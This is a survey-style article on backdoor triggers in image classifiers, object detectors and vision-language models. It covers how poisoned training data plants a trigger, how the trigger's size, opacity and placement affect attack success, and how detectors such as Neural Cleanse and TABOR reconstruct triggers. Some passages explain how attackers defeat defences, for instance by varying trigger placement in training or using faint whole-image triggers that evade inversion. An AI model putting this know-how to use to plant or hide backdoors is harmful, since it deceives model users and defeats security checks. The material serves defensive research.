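# Backdoor triggers of varying size and location, and how they are detected

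## What a backdoor trigger is and where a defender can look for it

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "ship" or "frog", works normally until a picture contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. It then gives the answer the attacker picked. Researchers have made working triggers out of one bright pixel, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, a pair of reading glasses, and a cartoon blended faintly into the whole image. Most detectors rely on an assumption about the trigger's appearance, often that it is small, and a detector built for one kind of trigger often misses another.

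Training a large network takes a lot of computing, so many users pay an outside company to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in such a model. An attacker can also plant one with far less access. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face-recognition systems by adding around 50 images to a training set of some 600,000, without knowing anything about the model.

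### Training, loss and the input gradient

A classifier of this kind is a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Much of the research uses an image dataset called CIFAR-10, which *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) found to be the predominant choice in its review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The network therefore receives each image as a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

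The loss measures how wrong the network is during training. A common version, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the label is "ship" and the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The training algorithm repeatedly adds up the loss over all the training images, works out how the total would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total.

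The input gradient uses the same calculus, applied to the image instead of the weights. It measures how much the loss would change if each of the image's 3,072 values went up slightly while the weights stayed fixed. The result is another vector of 3,072 numbers, in which a large positive or negative entry marks a value to which the loss is sensitive. The gradient also depends on the label used in the loss, so the same picture of a ship gives different gradients with the labels "ship" and "frog". *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) bases its detector on this gradient.

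### How mislabelled images plant a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, the attacker takes some training images, adds the trigger to each, and gives them all the label that the trigger should produce. Nothing else about the training has to change. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it out, the training algorithm still minimises the ordinary loss, but the total now has two parts:

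total loss = (loss over the clean images) + (loss over the poisoned images)

Suppose the poisoned images are ships labeled "frog". A network that has only learned what ships look like will have a high loss on these images. Calling every ship a frog would lower that loss but raise the loss on the clean ships. The trigger appears on all the poisoned ships and none of the clean ones, so a network that treats it as overwhelming evidence for "frog" can keep both losses low. Training tends to find weights that do this.

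Gu and colleagues put backdoors in networks that classify handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and more than 99.9% of triggered images received the attacker's label. A buyer who tests such a network on held-out clean images will therefore find nothing wrong with it. In networks trained to raise the label of every triggered digit by one, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that apparently only recognised the trigger.

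Some attackers leave the labels unchanged and hide the trigger in images that already belong to the class they want the model to predict. These clean-label attacks are harder to spot by eye than attacks that change labels, where anyone checking the data would notice a ship labeled "frog".

### Classes and rates

The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images, and the base class is the one those images actually belong to. In the example above, the target class is "frog" and the base class is "ship". Some backdoors work only on images from a single base class, while others work on images from any class.

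The poison ratio is the share of images that are poisoned, and it depends on which set of images is counted. In their main experiments, Chan and Ong poisoned 10% of the base class, which for CIFAR-10 is 500 of 5,000 images. Those 500 images then carry the target label, so the target class grows to 5,500 images, of which about 9% are poisoned. The same 500 images make up 1% of the whole training set of 50,000. Guo and colleagues use separate symbols for the ratio in the whole set and the ratio within a class, but many papers do not. The distinction matters when comparing results. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common poisoning rates in the literature, so an attack that poisons 10% of a class may be at the low end of the usual range.

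The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Testers leave out images that already belong to the target class, since those would count as successes with or without a backdoor. If the target class is frog, and a tester adds the trigger to all 1,000 ship images in the CIFAR-10 test set and the model classifies 980 of them as frogs, the attack success rate is 98%.

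### The insertion formula and the two meanings of size

One formula covers most of the triggers in this literature. Chan and Ong, who call the trigger the poison pattern, write it for each value i of the image:

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢpᵢ

Here x is the clean image, p is the pattern, x′ is the triggered image and m is the mask. The mask has one entry for every value in the image, from 0 (keep the original value) to 1 (replace it completely), so it determines where the trigger appears and how strongly it shows.

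If the attacker replaces a single pixel, the mask is 1 in three places, one for each of the pixel's colour values, and 0 in the other 3,069. If the original pixel is a dull green (90, 120, 60) and the pattern is pure red (255, 0, 0), the formula gives 0 × 90 + 1 × 255 = 255 for the red value, and 0 for the green and the blue. The other pixels don't change, so the attacker has altered about 0.1% of the image.

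For a whole-image overlay at 20% opacity, the mask is 0.2 everywhere and the formula becomes x′ = 0.8x + 0.2p. If the picture has a value of 200 and the pattern 50, the result is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. Almost all of the 3,072 values change, but none by more than 0.2 × 255 = 51.

The "size" of a trigger in this literature can mean the area it changes or the strength of the change, and the two are independent. The single pixel makes the bigger change to any one value, up to 255 against 51 for the overlay, but the overlay's changes can add up to 156,672, against at most 765 for the pixel. *Poison as a Cure* has "variable-sized" attacks in its subtitle, and its experiments use just these two cases, one pixel at full strength and a whole image at 20%. The trigger with the larger area is therefore also the weaker one, so a difference between the two sets of results cannot by itself show whether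 area or strength was responsible.

*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a trigger by the size of a square patch, its opacity and its location, as separate quantities. Chen and colleagues used different opacities for training and attack. They blended glasses into the training images at 20% opacity, which made them hard for people to see, and then attacked with the glasses at full opacity, as if someone had put them on. With 57 poisoned images, one pattern of sunglasses still had an attack success rate above 90%. A defender would therefore be looking for a faint trigger in the training images and the same trigger at full opacity in the camera feed.

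The formula's single m and p can't describe attacks that bend the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, or attacks that compute a new trigger for every picture. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) argues that fixed patterns are still the more realistic threat in many settings, because an insider needs only access to the training data to use them, whereas input-specific triggers usually require control of the training algorithm as well as the data.

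### Where a defender can look

The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. The attacker must put the trigger pattern into the training set and later into a picture that the finished model sees. Between these two steps, the backdoor is stored in the model's weights. A defender can therefore look for it in the training data, the finished model or the input at run time, but in practice which of these are available depends on the defender's position.

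A defender who trains their own model has all the training data, including any poisoned images. They may have hundreds of copies of the trigger to compare, and they can train a network on the suspect data and study how it reacts to each image. But they don't know which images are poisoned, or whether any are. Chan and Ong's method applies to this case.

A customer who bought or downloaded the model usually has no access to its training data, and they have no example of the trigger. They may have the weights, or they may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Most detection methods assume they also have a small set of clean images. One approach, called trigger inversion, is to search the model for a pattern that would activate a backdoor. Neural Cleanse works this way.

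At run time the defender has the model and the picture that has just arrived. If an attack is under way, that picture contains the trigger, at whatever strength the attacker needs for it to work. But the defender has only that one picture to examine, and little time. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a detector that slows the system down is itself a hazard. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) detects triggers at run time by cutting out a suspicious region of the picture and pasting it onto other images.

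In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences operate after training, either by inspecting the model or by checking incoming images. Another 33% operate during training, and few work only on the data beforehand. Abad and colleagues think this neglects the stages where a defence would do more good, since after training the attack has already succeeded. They also acknowledge that people who rely on downloaded models never see the training data, so they can only act after training.

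### A planted trigger is not an adversarial patch

A sticker can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printed sticker that causes classifiers to report a toaster in almost any scene. A standard network, VGG16, identified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it reported a toaster with 99% confidence. To make the patch, they started from trained, untampered networks and followed the input gradient step by step, changing only the patch's pixels, to raise the probability of "toaster". They averaged over many images and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch.

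An adversarial patch looks just like a backdoor trigger from the outside, but it exploits something the model has already learned. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that the maker of an adversarial example has to analyse the model to find a feature it already associates with some class, while a backdoor attacker introduces the feature during training. The backdoor attacker can therefore choose any trigger, but the maker of a patch is limited to what already works on the model. When Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster instead of their optimised patch, it worked much less well. A planted trigger, in turn, has little effect on a model without the backdoor. In one of the traffic-sign experiments by Gu and colleagues, a network without the backdoor still classified 82% of signs correctly when they had a yellow square on them, compared with 1.3% for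 the backdoored network. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, adds that planted triggers usually succeed more often than patches, especially when the attacker wants one particular answer.

The distinction between planted and natural triggers matters a great deal to someone inspecting a finished model, but hardly at all to a defender at run time, because either kind of sticker in the picture is an attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a patch of roughly 22 × 22 changed pixels that acts like a trigger in a normally trained VGG16, though it is only a fifth of the size of the planted trigger chosen for comparison. Finding a small, powerful pattern therefore doesn't prove that anyone put it there. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme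 on detecting backdoors, treats such patches as a possible source of false alarms, and describes tests of whether the clean models most vulnerable to them are also the ones that detectors wrongly flag.

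## Why triggers differ in size and location

An attacker's choice of trigger depends on how easily the network learns the pattern, who might notice it, whether a camera has to capture it, and the network's task. These considerations conflict, so attackers with different aims choose very different triggers.

Models learn large, solid triggers more easily. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, note that small patches often fail to produce a strong backdoor, which they attribute to the weak gradient a small region produces during training.

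To conceal a trigger, an attacker can shrink the patch or spread a faint change over the whole picture. Which works better depends on who is looking. Someone scrolling through training images may miss a faint overlay but notice a bright square in the corner. A sticker on a real stop sign is visible to anyone standing in front of it, but they have no reason to suspect it.

Most faint triggers are impractical when the model's input comes from a camera. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DETOUR* that lighting, printing and partial obstruction can weaken a blended trigger until it fails, so they used an ordinary mug instead. The attacker also loses much of the control over the trigger's size and location, since an object looks smaller from further away and can appear anywhere in the frame.

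The task also limits a trigger's size and location. In the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues, the glasses had to sit on a face. When a system finds several objects in one scene, the attacker often puts the trigger on the object they want the system to get wrong, so the trigger's size has to depend on the object's size. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) made the trigger a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels, and left out any object for which that came to less than 4 pixels.

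### The spread in published attacks

Abad and colleagues' *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023) compares the settings of 19 published attacks. Gu and colleagues' triggers, of one or four pixels, are among the smallest. Another group used six patch sizes between 0.1% and 4% of the image, and a third group used patches from 4% to 10%. The largest patch listed is white and covers 25% of the image.

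Attackers often put the patch in the bottom-right corner, but some used any of the four corners, the centre, or the middle of the top or bottom edge, and one group placed it randomly. Thirteen of the 19 attacks have no entry for size or location, and most of these use patterns that change from image to image or that people can't see. Poison ratios range from 0.5% to 50%.

Because so many settings change at once, it is hard to tell from the original papers why one attack worked better than another. A small trigger that works when half the training set is poisoned might fail completely when only 1% is. Abad and colleagues therefore tested every combination of a limited set of options.

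### Size, position and network in 11,120 models

The experiments used a square patch pasted into images from three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The patch was black, white or green, and its side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side. It sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The poisoned images made up 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the whole training set. Each experiment was repeated five times, and four networks were tested: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Including some additional tests of whole-image triggers, the reported total was 11,120 backdoored models, plus 60 clean ones for comparison.

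The experiments used networks that had already been trained on a large image collection. Most of the weights were frozen and the rest were retrained on the poisoned data, a method called transfer learning. This makes the attacker's job harder, because fewer weights are free to learn the trigger.

Patch size made a large difference to the attack success rate. With a black patch in the bottom-right corner and 1% of the training set poisoned, the rate on ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when the patch's side increased from 6% to 8% of the image's. With a black patch at the top right, the rate on GoogLeNet rose from around 10% to more than 80%. On the handwritten digits, the rate on AlexNet stayed at around 10% with the two smaller patches and reached up to 80% with the largest.

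A 10% success rate on a ten-class dataset probably means the network had learned no backdoor, because the study's success formula does not seem to exclude images that already belong to the target class, which make up about a tenth of the test set. Enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's side increases its area by less than 80%. The change therefore looks more like a threshold than a steady improvement, with the network missing the trigger below a certain size and the attack working most of the time slightly above it.

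Abad and colleagues conclude that the trigger's size matters more than the poison ratio. Poisoning more images could help the attack a great deal with the smallest patches, but made almost no difference with the largest. An attacker who can poison only a few training images can therefore compensate with a bigger patch, which leaves fewer poisoned images for a defender to find in the training set.

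Gu and colleagues succeeded with a single-pixel trigger, but they trained their digit networks from scratch and, according to the comparison table, poisoned at least 10% of the training set, five times the highest ratio that Abad and colleagues tried. Abad and colleagues also found that backdoors are easier to plant when more of the network's weights can change. So a single-pixel trigger can work if the attacker has enough control over the training.

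#### Position

No position was best in every case. On the digits and CIFAR-10, all but the largest patches worked about equally well in any corner and worse in the middle, where they cover part of the digit or object. Position hardly mattered for the largest patches on these two datasets.

The result was the opposite on TinyImageNet, where patches in the middle worked and patches in the corners mostly had success rates of around 0%. The exception was the largest green patch, which reached up to 40% in a corner. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre, but they did not test this explanation.

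A trigger's visibility also depends on the background of the images it appears in. Most of the digit images are black around the edges, so a black patch in the corner changes almost nothing. Its success rate was low, while a white patch in the same place worked.

#### Network

VGG was usually the easiest network to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. When Abad and colleagues froze AlexNet in the same way as the other networks, the attack success rate was close to 0%, and they had to train its whole final block of layers to make the backdoor work. They think networks with more capacity are more vulnerable because they can memorise a pattern from a few examples. Capacity can't fully explain the difference, though, because the final layers of AlexNet and VGG are very similar. They suspect that the placement of dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, also plays a role,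 but say they are not sure.

Koffas (2021) had reached similar conclusions in a master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, which covered images, text and sound. Attacks with larger triggers succeeded more often in almost all cases, while the effect of position depended on the network. Koffas also co-wrote the 2023 study, so its agreement with the thesis is not independent confirmation.

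#### Whole-image triggers

The finding that bigger triggers work better holds for solid patches. Abad and colleagues also tested two triggers as large as the image itself: WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and SSBA, which adds a faint pattern computed separately for each image. With 2% of the training set poisoned, SSBA succeeded at most 90% of the time and WaNet 59%, compared with 99% for the patches. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached up to 50% and WaNet 12%.

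These triggers have the largest possible area, so they probably perform poorly because the changes they make are weak and varied. To conceal the trigger this way, the attacker has to poison more images. Abad and colleagues did not vary the opacity of the patches, which would have directly separated the effect of area from that of strength, and they list this as a limitation.

They also argue that earlier work focused too much on small triggers, and that people designing countermeasures should pay more attention to large ones. But their largest patch covered only 0.64% of the image, which is small compared with a pair of glasses on a face and even smaller compared with an overlay.

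### What happens when the trigger moves

An attacker who edits image files can put the trigger in exactly the same place every time, but one who sticks it on an object can't. To measure how much this matters, Li, Zhai and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the bottom-right corner (*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, 2020). The attack succeeded every time when the square was in that corner, but the success rate fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels.

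A shift of two or three pixels is less than 10% of the image's width, but it is about the width of the trigger. After a shift of three pixels, the square no longer overlaps its old position. The training also encouraged the network to rely on the trigger's exact position. Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training set, and they randomly shifted the clean images before adding the trigger, so the trigger always appeared in the same place. If a victim's training software cropped and flipped the images after the attacker had poisoned them, the trigger would move too, and the backdoor would probably tolerate more displacement.

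Li and colleagues used a mid-grey value of 128 for the light parts of the square. Making these parts darker at test time sharply reduced the success rate, but making them brighter did not. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, who succeeded with glasses that were fainter in training than in the attack.

Li and colleagues based a simple defence on this weakness. Before classifying a picture, the defender flips it left to right, or shrinks it by a few pixels and pads it back to its original size with a black border of random width. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or have access to the weights. On VGG-19, flipping reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 91.0%, and shrinking by four pixels reduced it to 87.6%.

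The attacker can counter this just as simply by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, that Li and colleagues measured on VGG-19.

| Trigger | Placement in training | Picture unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | Fixed | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
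| Solid square | Varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Square at 20% opacity | Fixed | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Square at 20% opacity | Varied | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Symmetrical clean-label trigger | Fixed | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Symmetrical clean-label trigger | Varied | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

When testing the varied triggers, Li and colleagues also flipped and shrank the clean training images, because the network might otherwise have learned to treat the black border as a trigger. Flipping does nothing against the symmetrical trigger, which looks the same afterwards. This was also the only trigger that varied training weakened much, with its success rate on unchanged images falling from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had too few poisoned images to learn from.

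The researchers also printed CIFAR-10 images with the trigger on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained with varied trigger placements classified every photograph as a deer, the target class, while the network trained with a fixed placement classified every one correctly. This shows that the attack can work through a camera, but the paper includes too few photographs to estimate how often it would.

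Some networks still respond to a trigger that has moved, even without special training. Many image classifiers end with a step called global average pooling, which averages the strength of each detected feature over the whole picture. This preserves how strongly the feature appeared but discards its location. Koffas used this to make triggers that worked in positions not used in training, without poisoning more data. Flipping or slightly shifting the image is therefore a weak basis for a defence, because it works only if the attacker trained with the trigger in one position and the network keeps track of position. The defender usually can't check either condition.

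### Object detectors and vision-language models

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras use object detectors, and a trigger can be near the camera or far from it, and almost anywhere in the picture. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the trigger size and placement used in training also matter for detectors, sometimes more than for small classifiers.

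#### Placement

Liu and colleagues tested an object detector called DETR on 640 × 640 pixel images with a 50 × 50 pixel trigger. They tried six attack goals, such as changing the labels of objects or making them disappear. When the trigger had always been in the top-left corner during training, the attack succeeded 94% of the time in that corner. When they moved the trigger across the whole image in 50-pixel steps, the average success rate over all positions was about 20%, ranging from 4% to 58% depending on the goal.

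After training with varied placements, the average success rate over all positions rose to 91%, with almost no loss in the original corner. Liu and colleagues also varied the trigger's size and viewing angle during this training, so placement may not account for the whole improvement. In a smaller experiment, they varied only the placement, alternating between two positions. The average rose from 6% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair, but the trigger still worked mostly near the trained positions.

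These attacks need a lot of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training images when the goal was to change labels and 70% when it was to make objects disappear, compared with at most 2% in the classifier experiments by Abad and colleagues. An outsider who slips a few pictures into a public dataset could not poison this much of it. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the attacker supplies the finished model.

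Dunnett and colleagues found that varying a trigger's placement can make an attack less successful. They trained detectors on traffic signs with a blue square, either in a fixed position on the sign or in random positions, and tested each detector on images with the same kind of placement. For an existing attack that changes a sign's label, random placement lowered the success rate from 96% to 94% on one detector and from 94% to 83% on another. The drop was much larger for an existing attack that makes signs disappear, from 62% to 33% on one detector and from 65% to 23% on another.

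Dunnett and colleagues also tested on photographs of real signs with a real blue square attached. For the attack on labels, the difference between fixed and random training was mostly small. Fixed training gave 80% and random training 73% on one detector, and 94% and 98% on another. Moving from edited images to photographs could reduce attack success much more. One of their own disappearance attacks, which used a fixed trigger, fell from 94% to 60%.

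#### Size

A trigger can fail when its size changes, even if it stays in the same place. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a 50-pixel trigger that replaced the pixels underneath, then resized it at test time without moving its corner. The success rate was 87% at the original size, around 70% at 100 pixels, and below 10% at 10 pixels. An attacker who trained on only one size of this trigger would therefore do better with it too close to the camera than too far away. When the researchers added the trigger's values to the picture instead, enlarging it reduced success nearly as much as shrinking it.

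Dunnett and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in an earlier disappearance attack, whose designers had trained and tested it with one fixed trigger size. Those tests made the attack look stronger than it would be in use. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to fit each object, as if someone had stuck it there, the success rate fell by 19 to 24 percentage points on three detectors. After training with random sizes, the difference was about 2 points or less.

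Raj and Arora measured trigger size relative to the object. They attacked a detector that finds whatever objects the user names in a text prompt, and made it mislabel vehicles. The attack succeeded 75% of the time when the trigger's sides were 5% as long as those of the object's box, 79% when they were 10% as long, and 90% when they were 50% as long. This 15-point gain is modest, given that the largest trigger covers a hundred times the area of the smallest. They optimised the trigger's pattern along with the model, which probably helps small triggers succeed.

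Detection was less successful when trigger size differed between training and testing. A detector trained with triggers at 20% and tested at 10% had a success rate of 66%, compared with 75% for one trained and tested at 10%. Larger triggers are easier to learn, but learning one doesn't ensure that the model will recognise a smaller version.

#### Models that write text

Vision-language models take a picture and produce text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, planted backdoors that make these models insert a phrase the attacker chose into an otherwise sensible caption. Lyu tested square noise patches of 15, 20, 25 and 30 pixels in each of the four corners, in the centre and in random places. The attack succeeded between 97.2% and 100% of the time in all 24 combinations. In a separate test of size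 alone, even a 10-pixel patch worked 99.7% of the time, so there was no sign of the size threshold that Abad and colleagues found in classifiers.

Lyu concludes that the attack is resilient to changes in size and position, but the table of results may support a narrower claim. Captions for clean pictures, which contain no trigger, differ in quality between nearly all the combinations of size and position. This suggests that Lyu trained a separate model for each combination. If so, the results show that a model can learn a trigger of any of these sizes in any of these places, but not that a single model will respond when its trigger moves or shrinks. Lyu's standard version does put the trigger in a random place in each training picture, so it may well work anywhere in the image. Liu and colleagues tested a single trained DETR model by sliding one trigger across the picture, and the same test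 would show whether Lyu's trigger works anywhere.

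## Reconstructing the trigger from a suspect model

Trigger inversion is a method for a defender who has the finished model but no example of the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify ordinary pictures as that class. This pattern should be fairly large for every class in a clean model, but much smaller for the target class in a backdoored model, because the trigger already provides a shortcut to that class.

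Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a detector in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), and most later inversion methods build on it. The defender needs the model, a set of clean, correctly labelled images, and enough computing power to run one search per class.

### The search for a mask and a pattern

The search uses the insertion formula x′ = (1 − m)x + mp, but now the mask m and the pattern p are the unknowns. For a candidate class t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this total over the clean pictures:

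L(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the picture with the pattern added, and L is the cross-entropy loss with t as the label. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model output t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the entries in the mask, so it grows with the area and strength of the pattern. The number λ sets the weight given to size.

An optimiser lowers the total in small steps, much as in training, but it changes the mask and pattern while the model's weights stay fixed. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 because entries limited to exactly 0 or 1 could not change in small steps.

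If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working, and if it is too low, the mask can spread over the whole picture. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures end up in class t. Every class then gets a pattern that works, and the defender only has to compare the patterns' sizes.

The mask in Neural Cleanse has one entry per pixel, which applies to all three colour values. A solid 4 × 4 square therefore has a mask size of 16. An overlay at 20% opacity on a 32 × 32 picture has a mask size of 1,024 × 0.2 = 204.8, slightly more than a solid 14 × 14 square. A trigger that people can barely see may therefore still have a large mask size.

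### The anomaly index

After the searches, the defender has one mask size per class and has to decide whether any is abnormally small. Suppose a model has ten classes, with mask sizes of 14, 68, 72, 75, 79, 81, 84, 88, 93 and 96.

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 80. The distances from the median are 66, 12, 8, 5, 1, 1, 4, 8, 13 and 16. The median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 8. The anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by a scaled version of the MAD:

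anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The class with a mask size of 14 has an index of 66 / (1.4826 × 8) = 5.6. The class with the next smallest mask, at 68, has an index of 1.0. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it would flag only the first class.

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The median is a better basis than the mean because one extreme value hardly affects it. With the mean and standard deviation of the same ten sizes, the suspicious class would be only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because its own small mask increases the spread.

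Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. In four of them, the trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner that covered about 1% of the picture. The other two were face-recognition models that another group had backdoored with triggers covering 7%. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2.

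In two models, the method also flagged classes that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition model. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. Chance can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method flagged no classes in the clean version of this model.

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on this model, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others. For the largest models they tested, a full search could take up to 17 days.

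The defender can also use a recovered pattern to help repair the model by adding it to some clean pictures, keeping the correct labels, and briefly training the model on them. This reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

### Why the method presumes a small trigger

The trigger is a pattern that moves pictures into the target class, so the smallest such pattern can't be larger than the trigger. A search that works well will therefore find a small mask for the target class when the trigger is small, but the mask may be large if the trigger is large.

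In the ten-class example, a class is flagged only if its mask size is below about 56, which is 80 minus twice the scaled MAD. If the target class had a mask of 60 instead of 14, its index would be 1.7 and the model would pass as clean, even though the mask would still be the smallest of the ten. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption that triggers are small by arguing that an attacker will want to avoid notice. Chan and Ong criticise this assumption because a faint trigger can cover the whole picture without being obvious.

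To find the largest trigger the method could detect, Wang and colleagues trained traffic-sign models on GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 classes and 32 × 32 pixel images. The triggers were white squares from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. Larger triggers produced larger recovered masks. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target class's mask was no longer distinguishable from the others and the index fell below 2.

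The size limit varied between models. Neural Cleanse detected triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in a digit model with ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the masks of the other classes, which tend to be larger when a model has more classes. To be detected, the trigger therefore has to be small compared with the patterns that would fool the model even without a backdoor.

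#### When a large trigger leaves a small shortcut

A model may respond to much less than the full trigger. In the two models with triggers covering 7% of the picture, the original mask sizes were about 3,500 and 3,600, but Neural Cleanse found patterns with sizes of 311 and 574 that also activated the backdoor. These patterns looked different from the real triggers and were in different places. For the square triggers covering 1% of the picture, the recovered patterns were in the right place, though sometimes smaller than the originals. In the traffic-sign model, the recovered mask size was 14.7, compared with 16 for the trigger.

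These results mean that a defender can't predict from the trigger's size alone whether inversion will work. Inversion can also identify the target class without showing what the trigger looks like, which is a problem for a defender who wants to search stored images for the trigger.

Faint triggers that cover the whole image can leave no such shortcut. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack that changes every pixel slightly. Neural Cleanse gave it anomaly indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, well below the detection threshold of 2. The proposed explanation is that the penalty on mask size steers the search towards small, solid patterns. Changing the penalty may not fix this. DeBackdoor, a detector that searches for triggers using only the model's outputs, also missed the attack when set to look for faint additive patterns. For the true target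 class, its best pattern worked 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on the ImageNet set, while its threshold for reporting a backdoor is typically 90%.

#### More than one trigger or target

The number of backdoors also matters, because Neural Cleanse compares classes with one another. If an attacker gives many classes their own trigger, small masks are no longer unusual. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, so a person looking at the patterns could have noticed them.

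An attacker can also give one class several triggers. Wang and colleagues used nine triggers for the same class, each a 4 × 4 white square in a different place. One run of the method found and removed only one of the nine. After three rounds of detection and repair, every trigger's success rate was below 5%.

Backdoors that work only on pictures from certain base classes need a different search. Wang and colleagues suggest searching once for every pair of base and target classes. A model with 43 classes would need 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43.

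### TABOR's tests of size, shape and position

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that Neural Cleanse almost completely fails when the trigger's size, shape and location vary. They trained 40 backdoored models, half on GTSRB traffic signs and half on 224 × 224-pixel photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The triggers were squares in the top-left or bottom-right corner and Firefox logos in the top-right or bottom-left. Each came in five sizes, from 6 to 14 pixels wide on the traffic signs and from 20 to 100 on the photographs. Since no corner had both shapes, the results can't separate the effect of shape from that of position.

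They measured whether each method identified the backdoor and how well it recovered the trigger. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the real trigger, and recall is the share of the real trigger that the mask covers. If the real trigger covers 100 pixels and the recovered mask has 50 solid pixels, 40 of them on the trigger, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4.

The table shows the TABOR paper's results for its own method and for Neural Cleanse. Each row covers ten models, with precision and recall averaged over them.

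| Dataset and trigger | Backdoors found, Neural Cleanse | Backdoors found, TABOR | Precision, Neural Cleanse | Precision, TABOR | Recall, Neural Cleanse | Recall, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, square | 1 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, logo | 4 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Photographs, square | 1 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Photographs, logo | 1 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

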